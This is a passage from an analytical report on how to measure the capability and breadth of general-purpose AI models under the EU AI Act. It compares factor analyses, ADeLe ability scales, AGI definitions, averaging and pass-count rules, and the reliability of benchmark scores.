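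Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which means working out which actions are possible and what each would change. It improved with model size and with longer reasoning. The second, structural enumeration, means working out which situations are reachable and which steps every route must include. It hardly improved with either model size or longer reasoning. A single planning score would rise as models grew and hide their remaining weakness in structural enumeration.

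Unlike most studies in this area, this one includes an intervention. Giving a 27-billion-parameter model a complete and correct list of reachable situations raised its accuracy on one kind of reachability problem from 57% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a misleading list lowered accuracy. Adding these results to the analysis raised the estimate of the model's second ability but not its first. Because the list does part of the task for the model, the experiment does more to identify the failing step than to measure a separate ability. Still, it is stronger evidence than correlations alone. The second dimension brought only a small practical gain, raising accuracy in predicting held-out answers from 84.7% to 86.1%. The study also covers only one planning benchmark and no leading commercial models.

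### When prediction is enough

A regulator might reasonably reply that the factor's cause doesn't matter as long as the factor predicts how models will do on new tasks. There is evidence that it often does. Kearns describes 2024 work on observational scaling laws that used components from a few standard benchmarks to predict performance on more complex tasks, and did so better than methods based on compute or parameter count.

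Epoch AI suggested a sharper test: finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) comes close to this by scoring 14 models on 950 metrics outside the usual benchmarks. The first component explained 80% of the variance, compared with 9% in shuffled data, and a model's position on it correlated at 0.95 with the paper's main measure of capability. The second component explained 5%, and the paper found no second capability dimension in the remaining variance. The sample is small, but the result supports the idea that the general factor extends beyond the tests developers compete on.

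Prediction becomes much less reliable for models stronger than any in the original table. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method used a model's results on some of a benchmark's questions to predict its score on the whole benchmark, which should be easier than predicting its score on a new task. Few did better than simply averaging the model's results on a random sample of questions. All of them relied on the new model resembling earlier ones, and they did markedly worse on stronger models. Adaptive tests are also weakest on these models, which matter most under the AI Act.

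More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has a judge compare pairs of models' answers on a test that is too easy for them, and uses the judgements to predict capability. The predictions carried over to more capable open models and to closed commercial ones. But the errors were larger for reasoning models, and no other method it tried on closed models was significantly better than the baseline.

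Prediction can also fail when a developer changes how it trains its models. Suppose coding and law scores correlate at 0.8 among existing models. If a new model is one standard deviation above average in coding, the best prediction is that it will be 0.8 standard deviations above average in law. But if its developer raised the coding score with training that helps only with coding, the law score may not have risen at all. The correlation was a sound basis for predictions only about models trained in the usual way. Such exceptions would be rare in the deep world, because better coding would bring better legal work. In the contingent world, any developer could build one to serve a specialised market or to influence its regulatory status.

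Separate abilities may predict a model's performance better than a single general factor does. The ADeLe Team matches a model's levels on 18 abilities to the demands of each question. In tests of 15 models on unfamiliar tasks, about 80% of the time this method gave a higher predicted chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The team says a single dimension predicts less well, but its summary gives no comparable figure.

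A regulator can test the factor's predictions without deciding what the factor is. It could keep several benchmarks secret, predict each new model's scores on them from its scores on public benchmarks, and then run the secret ones. Large errors for a model would be a reason not to rely on its overall score. The secret benchmarks would have to include the tasks the law covers, since accurate predictions in mathematics would not show that the factor predicts performance in biology.

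## Measuring breadth separately from overall level

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires breadth as well as competence, and a single overall score can hide a lack of breadth. Suppose one model scores 4 in each of four domains and another scores 6, 6, 2 and 2. Both average 4, and they also get the same factor score if the domains have equal loadings and spreads.

Other ways of combining the same numbers separate the two models. The harmonic mean divides the number of domains by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, which gives low scores more influence. For the uneven model it is

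4 / (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 3,

while for the even model it is still 4. A rule that requires at least 4 in three of the four domains would also pass the even model and fail the uneven one.

Contrary to the ADeLe Team's view, language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have "jagged", or uneven, profiles, because a factor describes a population. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that a population with a strong general factor can still contain a few very specialised members. It also reports that when 496 people solved 23 mazes, no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general by the paper's own measure. A legal test has to classify one model at a time, so it needs a measure that applies to a single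 model.

### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start with a curve ψ(h), the share of questions of difficulty h that a test-taker gets right. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh.

The spread measures how far the curve departs from a single sharp drop, and generality is its inverse:

S = √(2∫hψ(h) dh − Ψ²), Γ = 1/S.

These three invented curves have the same capability:

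| Success rate by difficulty | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% up to 4, then 0% | 4 | 0 | infinite |
| 100% up to 2, 50% from 2 to 6, then 0% | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 50% up to 8, then 0% | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

On this definition, a model is fully general if it solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond. If it solves hard questions but fails easier ones, there is probably some kind of question it can't handle.

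The measure can reveal specialisation that nobody thought to look for, because it doesn't require researchers to sort tasks into types beforehand. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed easy ones that followed other patterns. These programs had high capability but lower generality than most of the people.

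However, the measure does not show whether a model is uneven across domains or whether the test covered enough of them. Suppose the model with the profile 6, 6, 2, 2 solves everything up to its level in each domain, and the test has equally many questions from each domain at every difficulty. Its overall success rate is then 100% up to difficulty 2 and 50% from 2 to 6, as in the middle row of the table, which gives it a generality of 0.5. A model with that same pattern of success within every domain would also get 0.5, even though it is equally good in all of them. And if the test left out the two domains where the uneven model scored 2, that model's generality would be infinite, because its curve would have a single drop at 6.

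A model that solves only trivial questions can also have infinite generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept this and give the example of an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing else. A regulator would therefore have to set a minimum capability alongside any minimum generality.

A program's measured generality also depends on how the tester measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. When they based difficulty on how many similar flowers belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they instead used the number of conditions needed to identify the flower, it was a support vector machine, which works quite differently. Comparing the difficulty of a contract and a chemical equation is even harder, and a regulator would need a common scale for both.

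### Ability profiles from rated questions

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", supplies such scales. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 of them, each with a written guide for rating a question's demands from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal expression, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed closely with those of five human raters, with an average score of 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

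Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against demand, separately for each scale. A model that fails a question needing level 3 arithmetic and level 5 chemistry might have failed because of the chemistry, so the point for level 3 arithmetic includes only questions whose other demands are no higher than 3. A smooth curve through the points gives the model's ability on that scale, which is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities together form the model's capability profile.

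One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning from examples. It correctly answers 90.5% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in which a typical question requires only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. It correctly answers 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems that require about 4 and sometimes 5.

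The ratings can also show that a benchmark's name is misleading. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but according to the ratings, it mainly separates models by their knowledge of the applied and social sciences. An adviser who used it to measure reasoning would be measuring the wrong domain.

A model's ADeLe profile, unlike a factor score, does not change when other models are added to the comparison. This is an advantage for a law, because a provider could calculate its model's result without waiting for anyone else's. The scales still depend on the written guides and on the model that applies them, so a regulator would have to keep both constant.

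The evidence that the demand ratings predict performance is good but not conclusive. The predictions ranked a success above a failure about 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, but only about 75% of the time on unfamiliar benchmarks. They came from a separate statistical model trained on each language model's record of successes and failures, so their accuracy supports the demand ratings more directly than it supports the 18 ability numbers.

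ADeLe's first version covers only text, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it has very few good questions at level 5 or above, so an ability score above 5 is mostly extrapolated from the curve. Some of the scores for OpenAI's o1 were already above 5, and much stronger models have come out since.

### The framework for the Joint Research Centre

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies ADeLe to the Act's definition. The four authors wrote it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it represents their own views, not the Commission's. All four also worked on ADeLe, so their recommendation of it is not independent.

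Measuring breadth first requires deciding what counts as a distinct task, which the Act leaves open. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) shows why simply counting uses does not work. If a language model translates posts on a social network, its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and the model looks more or less general depending on the description.

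Burden and colleagues avoid counting uses by measuring mental abilities that many tasks share. They start from a list of 14, adapted from research on human intelligence and AI:

- memory
- sensing and movement
- vision
- hearing
- attention and search
- planning
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
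- understanding other minds
- judging one's own knowledge

To limit the burden on developers, they keep four abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They consider these the minimum for a general-purpose model, but accept that a different choice could be defensible. They leave out sensing and movement, for example, because many demanding mental tasks don't need a body.

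The assessment has four steps:

1. The evaluator specifies the model and any tools it may use, such as web search or a calculator, and gives every model the same tools.
2. The evaluator excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. This would probably exclude the protein model ESM3 before any scoring.
3. The evaluator tests the four domains in whichever medium suits the model best, such as text or speech. Competence in one medium is enough.
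4. The evaluator combines the domain scores into a decision.

### Norming the scales on people

To give the levels a meaning outside AI, Burden and colleagues propose that one person in 10ˡ should be able to solve a question at level l. That is one person in ten at level 1 and one in a thousand at level 3. The lower levels would need only dozens of answers per question. Level 5 would need about 100,000 people to find a single success, so the researchers suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts. Someone would also have to choose the reference group, since a chemistry question is much harder for the general public than for chemistry graduates.

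The study proposes this norming but does not carry it out. Its published scores are ordinary ADeLe levels, so a score of 4 does not mean that a model matches one person in 10,000. Burden and colleagues call 3.0 "intermediate" and 4.5 "well above average", which doesn't fit the normed scale, where 3.0 would mean one person in a thousand. They also suggest a "human-normed score of 50%" as a cut-off. If that means questions half of people can solve, it corresponds to a level of about 0.3. Any cut-off chosen on the present scale would have to be set again after norming.

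### Three means and a pass mark

Burden and colleagues combined the domain scores of 15 models in three ways. The arithmetic mean lets strengths make up fully for weaknesses. The geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, penalises weaknesses somewhat, and the harmonic mean penalises them most. These are some of the results:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
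| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

The choice of cut-off affects which models qualify far more than the choice of mean does. Eight of the 15 models reach both 3.0 and 3.5, four reach 4.0, and only o1 reaches 4.5. The same models qualify at each cut-off under all three means.

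Burden and colleagues suggest that a cut-off of 4.0 fits regulators' expectations, and say it includes models that people would intuitively call general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But their table gives GPT-4o a score of 3.90, so it would fail. Llama-3.1-405B would also fail, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model would pass. A cut-off of 3.0 would include all three but still exclude Llama-3.2-11B, which has about 11 billion parameters, even though Recital 98 treats one billion as a sign of significant generality. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether the recital is too generous or the cut-off is too strict.

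The three means give almost the same results because the tested models had even profiles. Burden and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean, as the simplest, may therefore be a reasonable choice. That holds for these 15 models, all general-purpose language models, but the means can disagree when a profile is uneven. With a cut-off of 4, an invented profile of 6, 6, 2, 2 passes on the arithmetic mean and fails on the other two. The study also did not include a speech transcriber, a model trained only for mathematics or any other real specialist, so it could not show whether the framework would recognise one.

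The profiles also look even partly because none of the four domains measures knowledge of particular fields. Zhou and colleagues found that small models trained to reason, including the DeepSeek-trained ones, were strong in reasoning but weak in knowledge. Leaving out knowledge probably helps explain how a 14-billion-parameter model could outscore GPT-4o. If the framework had included ADeLe's five knowledge scales, some of the profiles would have been less even and the choice of mean might have mattered more.

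### Counting the domains a model passes

Instead of taking a mean, a test can set a pass mark for each domain and count the passes. Burden and colleagues favour a rule such as passing three out of four domains, because even the best models have occasional blind spots and requiring all four would exclude models that most people would call general. They found that changing the required number by one could reclassify several models.

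The test of these rules counts six scores instead of four because it splits language into comprehension and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative. This gives language and reasoning twice the weight of the other two domains. A model that passed only in language and reasoning would have four passes out of six, but two out of four if each domain counted once. The law would therefore have to specify the domains as well as the number of passes.

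A pass count also ignores how far each score is from the pass mark. If the mark is 4, a profile of 4, 4, 4, 1 meets a three-out-of-four rule, although its harmonic mean is only 2.3. A profile of 3.9 in every domain has no passes. Adding a lower minimum for the remaining domain, say 2, would exclude the 4, 4, 4, 1 profile, but the 3.9 profile would still fail.

Even so, a pass count fits the Act's wording better than a mean does. The pass mark corresponds to performing tasks "competently", and the number of passes to "a wide range". With a mean, a regulator can't tell whether a result of 4 reflects moderate competence everywhere or excellence in half the domains. With a count, a provider can also see which domain its model failed.

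### Ten domains from human psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use many more domains and reach a very different picture of a leading model. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Their domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. It places a general factor above broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, and many narrow abilities below those. Each of the ten domains counts for 10% of the total. The scores below are percentages of the maximum in each domain:

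| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's profile is very uneven here. It scores 100 in reading and writing, 100 in mathematics and 70 in reasoning, the three domains closest to Burden and colleagues' four. Their arithmetic mean is 90 and their harmonic mean is 87.5, so GPT-5 would also look even on that narrower list. Its worst results are in memory, vision and speed, which the four-domain framework does not measure separately. How even a model looks depends heavily on which domains the tester includes.

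Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses these scores to run the test that Burden and colleagues could not. In Fourati's version, GPT-5 has an arithmetic mean of 58, a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. The choice of mean can therefore determine whether a system with a strongly uneven profile passes a threshold.

The figure of 16 depends heavily on how a zero score is handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. Without that replacement the result would be 0, and with a replacement of 1% it would be about 39. Harsh averages are also extremely sensitive to the lowest score. Raising memory storage from 0 to 30 would add only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but would raise the unadjusted geometric mean from 0 to about 54.

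Fourati averages the results over a continuous range of means, from arithmetic to harmonic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. To support this method, Fourati notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two different scales can be close by coincidence. For a legal test, a pass count would be easier to explain than an average of averages, and it doesn't require replacing zeros.

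### Weights and missing memory

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to the equal weights, because a system that cannot retain new information loses only 10 points out of 100. Reynolds doubts that anyone would call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable.

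The choice of weights can change which system ranks higher. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the total to sensing and movement and half to the average of the other abilities, scoring each ability as 0, 0.5 or 1. A chatbot with full marks in every mental ability but no body would get 0.5, while a robot with half marks in those abilities and full marks for sensing and movement would get 0.75. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills, so their approach would rank the chatbot first.

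The test by Hendrycks and colleagues also has practical drawbacks for a regulator. It specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, and people grade the results by hand, so two graders can give the same model different scores. They see the lack of fixed questions as a strength because the questions can change as models improve, but a provider facing a fine would want a result that others can reproduce. Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are no longer among the strongest models.

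The standard is also far higher than the Act requires. GPT-4 scored only 27%, yet it wrote, translated, summarised and programmed well enough that few people would deny it was general-purpose. A regulator could use the list of domains from this work, but not the requirement that a system match a well-educated adult in all of them.

### Whether human categories fit AI

Both the ten domains and the list of 14 draw on studies of people. The human categories come from factor analysis, so they reflect which abilities vary together among people, and the same abilities may not vary together among AI models. Burden and colleagues note that some psychologists already think the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory relies too much on factor analysis, and that applying it to AI requires careful translation.

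The human categories don't determine a single list of domains either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a table of 16 broad human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI definition. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. Leaving these out makes sense for software without a body, but it requires a judgment about which abilities matter that can't be based on psychology alone.

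Memory is the clearest case where the test fits AI models poorly. The essay *a bad definition of agi* objects to switching off external tools and then giving GPT-5 zero for long-term memory. People store memories in their heads, but a model can save notes in a database and search them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and hide real weaknesses. The essay argues in response that writing out a chain of reasoning is also a workaround, yet the test allows it.

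The essay has the better argument for the AI Act. The Act's definition covers models that can be built into many downstream products, which often supply search and storage. If a model with a database can reliably keep track of a client's case for months, it performs that task, whatever a psychologist would call the mechanism. The regulator should test models with the tools that ordinary products provide, and could also report the result without them.

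Human categories still have some use despite this objection. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a valid measure of intelligence only makes sense within a human frame of reference. That seems right for a law, which is concerned with work people want done and harm they might suffer. A regulator can decide that translation, medical advice and programming are distinct tasks without knowing how a model's abilities divide up internally.

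ADeLe's scales draw on research into animals and machines as well as people, and they don't assume that abilities go together as they do in humans. It treats two abilities as distinct if many tasks could plausibly need a lot of one and little of the other. In the 16,108 questions, most pairs of demands were weakly or moderately correlated, and only two pairs had correlations above 0.8. This suggests that most of the scales measure different things, although the correlations also depend on the choice of benchmarks.

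The ADeLe Team adds that the initial choice of categories is not very important, as long as researchers check which ones predict performance. But Zhou and colleagues report that the other sets they tried predicted performance much less well than their own 18, so the choice seems to matter for prediction. It also matters for a pass count, because each domain on the list is another chance to pass or fail.

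For the legal question, the adviser would do best to start with fields of work, such as law, medicine, programming and translation, and use ability scales like ADeLe's to check that the tests in each field measure what they should. The adviser should then try the draft rule on models whose status is clear, including some deliberately built for a narrow task, such as the Commission's example of a speech transcriber. If the rule classifies a transcriber as general-purpose or GPT-4o as narrow, the adviser should revise the fields or the pass mark before applying the rule to a disputed model.

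## Whether estimates hold when the tests change

A regulator will apply its rule for years, while developers release new kinds of model and old benchmarks saturate. A provider whose model lands near the cut-off can then challenge the result on four separate grounds:

- whether a second run of the same test gives the same score
- whether a different set of tests puts the models in the same order
- whether a test measures the same thing in different kinds of model
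- whether the scale keeps its meaning when new benchmarks replace old ones

Good evidence on one point does not settle the others. For example, if a benchmark's answers leaked into a model's training data, the model may get the same inflated score every time.

### Running the same test again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs of the same test can give different scores. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work by Hochlehnert and colleagues on mathematical reasoning, in which model rankings changed with the random seed, the prompt format, the rules for choosing the next word and even the hardware. A regulator can remove much of this variation by fixing the settings and averaging several runs.

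Published results often omit the settings needed to repeat a test. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

Changing the scoring rule can also change a score without any new run. Krsteski and colleagues rescored stored results from tasks with several checks each, using different rules. On the legal benchmark HarveyAI-Lab, agents completed 0.2% of tasks when they had to pass every check, but passed 29% of the checks on average. On TheAgentCompany, a set of office tasks, the figures were 15% and 34%. The order of the agents hardly changed between the two rules, with rank correlations of 0.975 and 0.986, although the samples had only 5 and 18 agents. A cut-off written as a percentage therefore depends heavily on the scoring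 rule, while a comparison with a reference model scored in the same way probably depends on it much less.

### What makes up a leaderboard score

Hardy and colleagues examined how far scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard reflect a general factor rather than other things. They used 4,287 entries submitted up to March 2025, with answers to individual questions from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH Level 5, BIG-Bench Hard, IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (informal reasoning in several steps). The benchmarks have more than 20,000 questions in total, too many to analyse together, so they drew small random sets of questions 400 times, fitted six factor structures to each set and combined the results. A conclusion that depended on particular questions would change from one draw to the next.

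| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures its own unrelated ability | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability explains all the correlations | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Each benchmark has its own ability, and these correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
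| Bifactor | Each question depends on a general factor and on an unrelated factor for its benchmark | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | As bifactor, but the benchmark factors can correlate | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The first three columns of figures are the fit indices used earlier for whole tests. AUC measures how good the predictions were for answers left out of the fitting. It is the chance that a correct answer had a higher predicted probability of success than a wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

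Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model. The correlated version fits the correlations better but predicts left-out answers much worse, which suggests that it has fitted noise. The case for the bifactor model is still weaker than the ranking suggests. Its CFI is below the usual minimum of 0.95 and its SRMR is above the usual maximum of 0.08, though the researchers note that those limits come from studies with fewer test-takers and questions. It also predicts left-out answers no better than a model with six unrelated abilities.

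Nearly half of the bifactor model's advantage in fit over a single-factor model comes from its flexibility. When the researchers randomly assigned questions to benchmarks and fitted the models again, the bifactor model's CFI fell from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the single-factor model's 0.76.

None of the six structures fully explained the correlations. Scores on pairs of questions from different benchmarks still tended to correlate after the analysis accounted for the factors, which violates the assumption of local independence. One possible cause is a trait the factors leave out, such as the ability to put answers in the required format. A model that formats answers badly will fail both mathematics and science questions, which makes the general factor look stronger. If a regulator moved to tests with different formatting rules, part of that factor could disappear.

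### Contributor, size and the general trend

Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance in benchmark scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%. The contributor (mainly the account that submitted the model) accounted for 8.6%, more than the model's architecture (4.2%) and type of tuning (1.9%) combined. Benchmark difficulty is the same for every model, so it can reasonably be left out when comparing models, which raises the contributor's share to about 15%. That share reflects differences in contributors' training data and methods, which the leaderboard does not record, rather than random noise.

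A separate calculation linked about 40% of the variance to model size. Only 13.5% came from a common trend of larger models scoring higher. The rest of the 40% came from differences in how much size helped, depending on the benchmark, the contributor and other circumstances.

The researchers express the stability of the size trend as

R = β² / (β² + V),

where β is the average gain in score for a tenfold increase in parameters and V is the variance of that gain from one context to another. For raw scores, β² is 1.12 times V, so R = 1.12 / 2.12 = 0.53. The standard deviation of the gain is then 94% of its average. If the gains are normally distributed, larger models would do *worse* in about one context in seven.

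For the general factor, R is 0.97, which implies a standard deviation of only about 18% of the average gain. Hardy and colleagues warn that the 0.97 and the 0.53 are not directly exchangeable. The 0.53 includes differences between benchmarks, the largest single source of instability. The 0.97 reflects only differences between random draws of questions from the same six benchmarks, so it does not show that the trend would hold if the benchmarks changed.

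Both figures also describe a trend across thousands of models. Researchers can know precisely how much the average model gains from extra parameters and still measure one model badly. The reliability of the factor scores is more relevant to a regulator. It was typically 0.85 for the general factor in the bifactor model, but below 0.3 for the factors specific to MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR. These reliabilities come from small sets of questions and would improve with longer tests. With tests this short, an adviser who used the benchmark-specific factors to measure a model's breadth would be measuring mostly noise.

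Model rankings were least stable at the top. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking with the ranking on the general factor after their adjustments. Only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of those in the top 10% did. Across the whole list, about 17% of pairs of models changed order.

This probably overstates the problem for a regulator. The adjusted estimates use a model's size and type of training to help estimate its ability, which pulls an unusual model's score towards those of similar models. A regulator should not lower a model's score because similar models do worse. The leaderboard also covers only openly available models, many of them closely related and with nearly equal scores, so small changes in score can move them many places.

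### Agreement between different sets of tests

Krsteski and colleagues compared their collection of agent results with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted the one-parameter formula to individual tasks, using the best scaffold for each model on each benchmark. The resulting ranking of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's. The correlation was 0.85 for programming (56 models) and 0.84 for mathematics (63 models). The two-parameter formula gave almost the same ranking.

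Even with a rank correlation of 0.84, the two indices rank nearly one in five pairs of models in opposite orders, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The indices are also not fully independent, because both include SWE-bench Verified and tasks from METR.

Zhu (2026) reports a higher figure in *The Price of Intelligence*, which measures how fast AI services become cheaper at constant quality. To hold quality constant, Zhu estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models. But Zhu's benchmark scores came from Epoch AI, so this mainly shows that two statistical methods rank models similarly when applied to much the same data. The estimates had a correlation of 0.70 across 69 models with human preferences collected by the website LMArena, a separate source.

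Zhu's estimates also had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date, so sorting the models by age would give close to the same order without any test results. Zhu accepts that almost any competent measure of capability would pass such checks.

Agreement is easy when models span several years because the differences between them are large compared with the errors. Suppose two indices each measure true capability with an independent error whose standard deviation is 4 points. If the models' true capabilities have a standard deviation of 9 points, the correlation between the indices is

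9² / (9² + 4²) = 0.84.

Among frontier models with a standard deviation of 3 points, it is

3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36.

The indices are equally accurate in both cases. The lower figure is the one that matters for judging "high-impact capabilities". The correlations of 0.84 and 0.93 pool models of different ages, so neither measures agreement among frontier models alone.

An adviser could calculate the correlation between results on the two sets of tests for models released in the past year, but the estimate would be imprecise. With 20 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. It may be more useful to check directly whether the legal decision changes with the tests, by counting how many models exceed the reference model on one set but not on the other.

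### Whether a test measures the same thing in every model

Measurement invariance means that models with the same position on the latent factor have the same expected score, whatever group they belong to. A mathematics benchmark that rewards long written working would violate this condition, because a reasoning model would score higher than a non-reasoning model with the same general ability. An index that relies on this benchmark would then overrate the reasoning model.

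With enough models, an adviser can test this by fitting a factor model to both groups at once:

x = τ + λη + ε.

This is the earlier factor model for a single benchmark with loading λ, plus a term τ for the expected score when the factor η is zero. The adviser first lets λ and τ differ between the groups, then requires equal λ, then equal τ as well. If the fit becomes clearly worse at either step, commonly measured as a fall in CFI of more than 0.01, the benchmark works differently in the two groups. Equal loadings are enough for comparing differences *within* each group, but comparing a model in one group with a model in the other also requires equal τ.

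This approach needs many models in each group. A simpler one tests each benchmark separately. Zhu used the formula

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d − γc) + error,

where s is the score, θ the model's ability, d the difficulty and a the discrimination. The variable c is 1 for models in one group and 0 for the rest, so γ is the extra difficulty that group faces. With a = 1 and γ = −0.5, models in the group would score 62% on a benchmark where equally able models outside it score 50%.

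Zhu applied this test to ten benchmarks, comparing models released in different years and allowing for scores that flatten out near the ceiling. Of the nine benchmarks with enough models, six worked differently for different release years: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC, the set of school science questions. Comparing models released before and after a benchmark's publication would be a better test for leaked answers, but most of the benchmarks are older than nearly all the models, so this was possible for only three. All three failed. Comparing groups of developers flagged three of the ten benchmarks. MATH Level 5 was the only benchmark that none of these comparisons flagged.

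Zhu considers the results consistent with contamination, meaning that newer models had seen the questions in training, but notes that models from different years also differ in other ways. One difference is that far more of the newer models reason at length before answering. Neither Zhu nor Hardy and colleagues compared reasoning with non-reasoning models directly, so their results cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of contamination.

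The leaderboard data do show a similar problem for another kind of training. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to follow a chat format did much better on IFEval than their general ability implied, and tended to do worse on MuSR. Replacing one of these benchmarks with the other would therefore change which models are favoured.

A regulator could test the effect of reasoning by using models that let users switch it on and off. On Epoch AI's scale, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If the only effect of reasoning were to raise a model's capability by 10 points, a model that scored 50% on both would rise to about 69% on WeirdML and 89% on ARC-AGI. A large rise on WeirdML with almost none on ARC-AGI would mean the scale does not measure ability in the same way in the two modes. The method can't detect an advantage that affects every benchmark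 in proportion to its slope, because higher ability would produce the same scores. Only tests of a different kind, such as real work, could show whether the gain is genuine.

### Carrying a scale from old benchmarks to new ones

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), a study of how quickly AI models lose commercial value, reports that the company Artificial Analysis rescales its composite index whenever it revises the benchmarks. A legal cut-off on such an index would change its meaning at every revision. Instead of using that index, the researchers fitted a one-factor item response theory (IRT) model to the full table of scores, with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o fixed at zero.

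A scale of this kind can span several generations of tests only if some benchmarks, called anchors, have scores for both older and newer models. Scores from a model tested on both an old and a new benchmark, like model R in the earlier example, show how much harder the new one is. Later models can then be tested on the new benchmark alone, and their results will still be on the old scale.

Errors in the anchor carry over to the new benchmark. If leaked answers to the old benchmark make the linking model look 0.5 more able than it is, the regulator will set the new benchmark's difficulty 0.5 too high, and every later model measured on it will appear 0.5 too able. Each further replacement can add another error. Four links that are each 0.1 too high put the scale 0.4 too high, while four independent errors of typical size 0.1 would add up to about 0.2.

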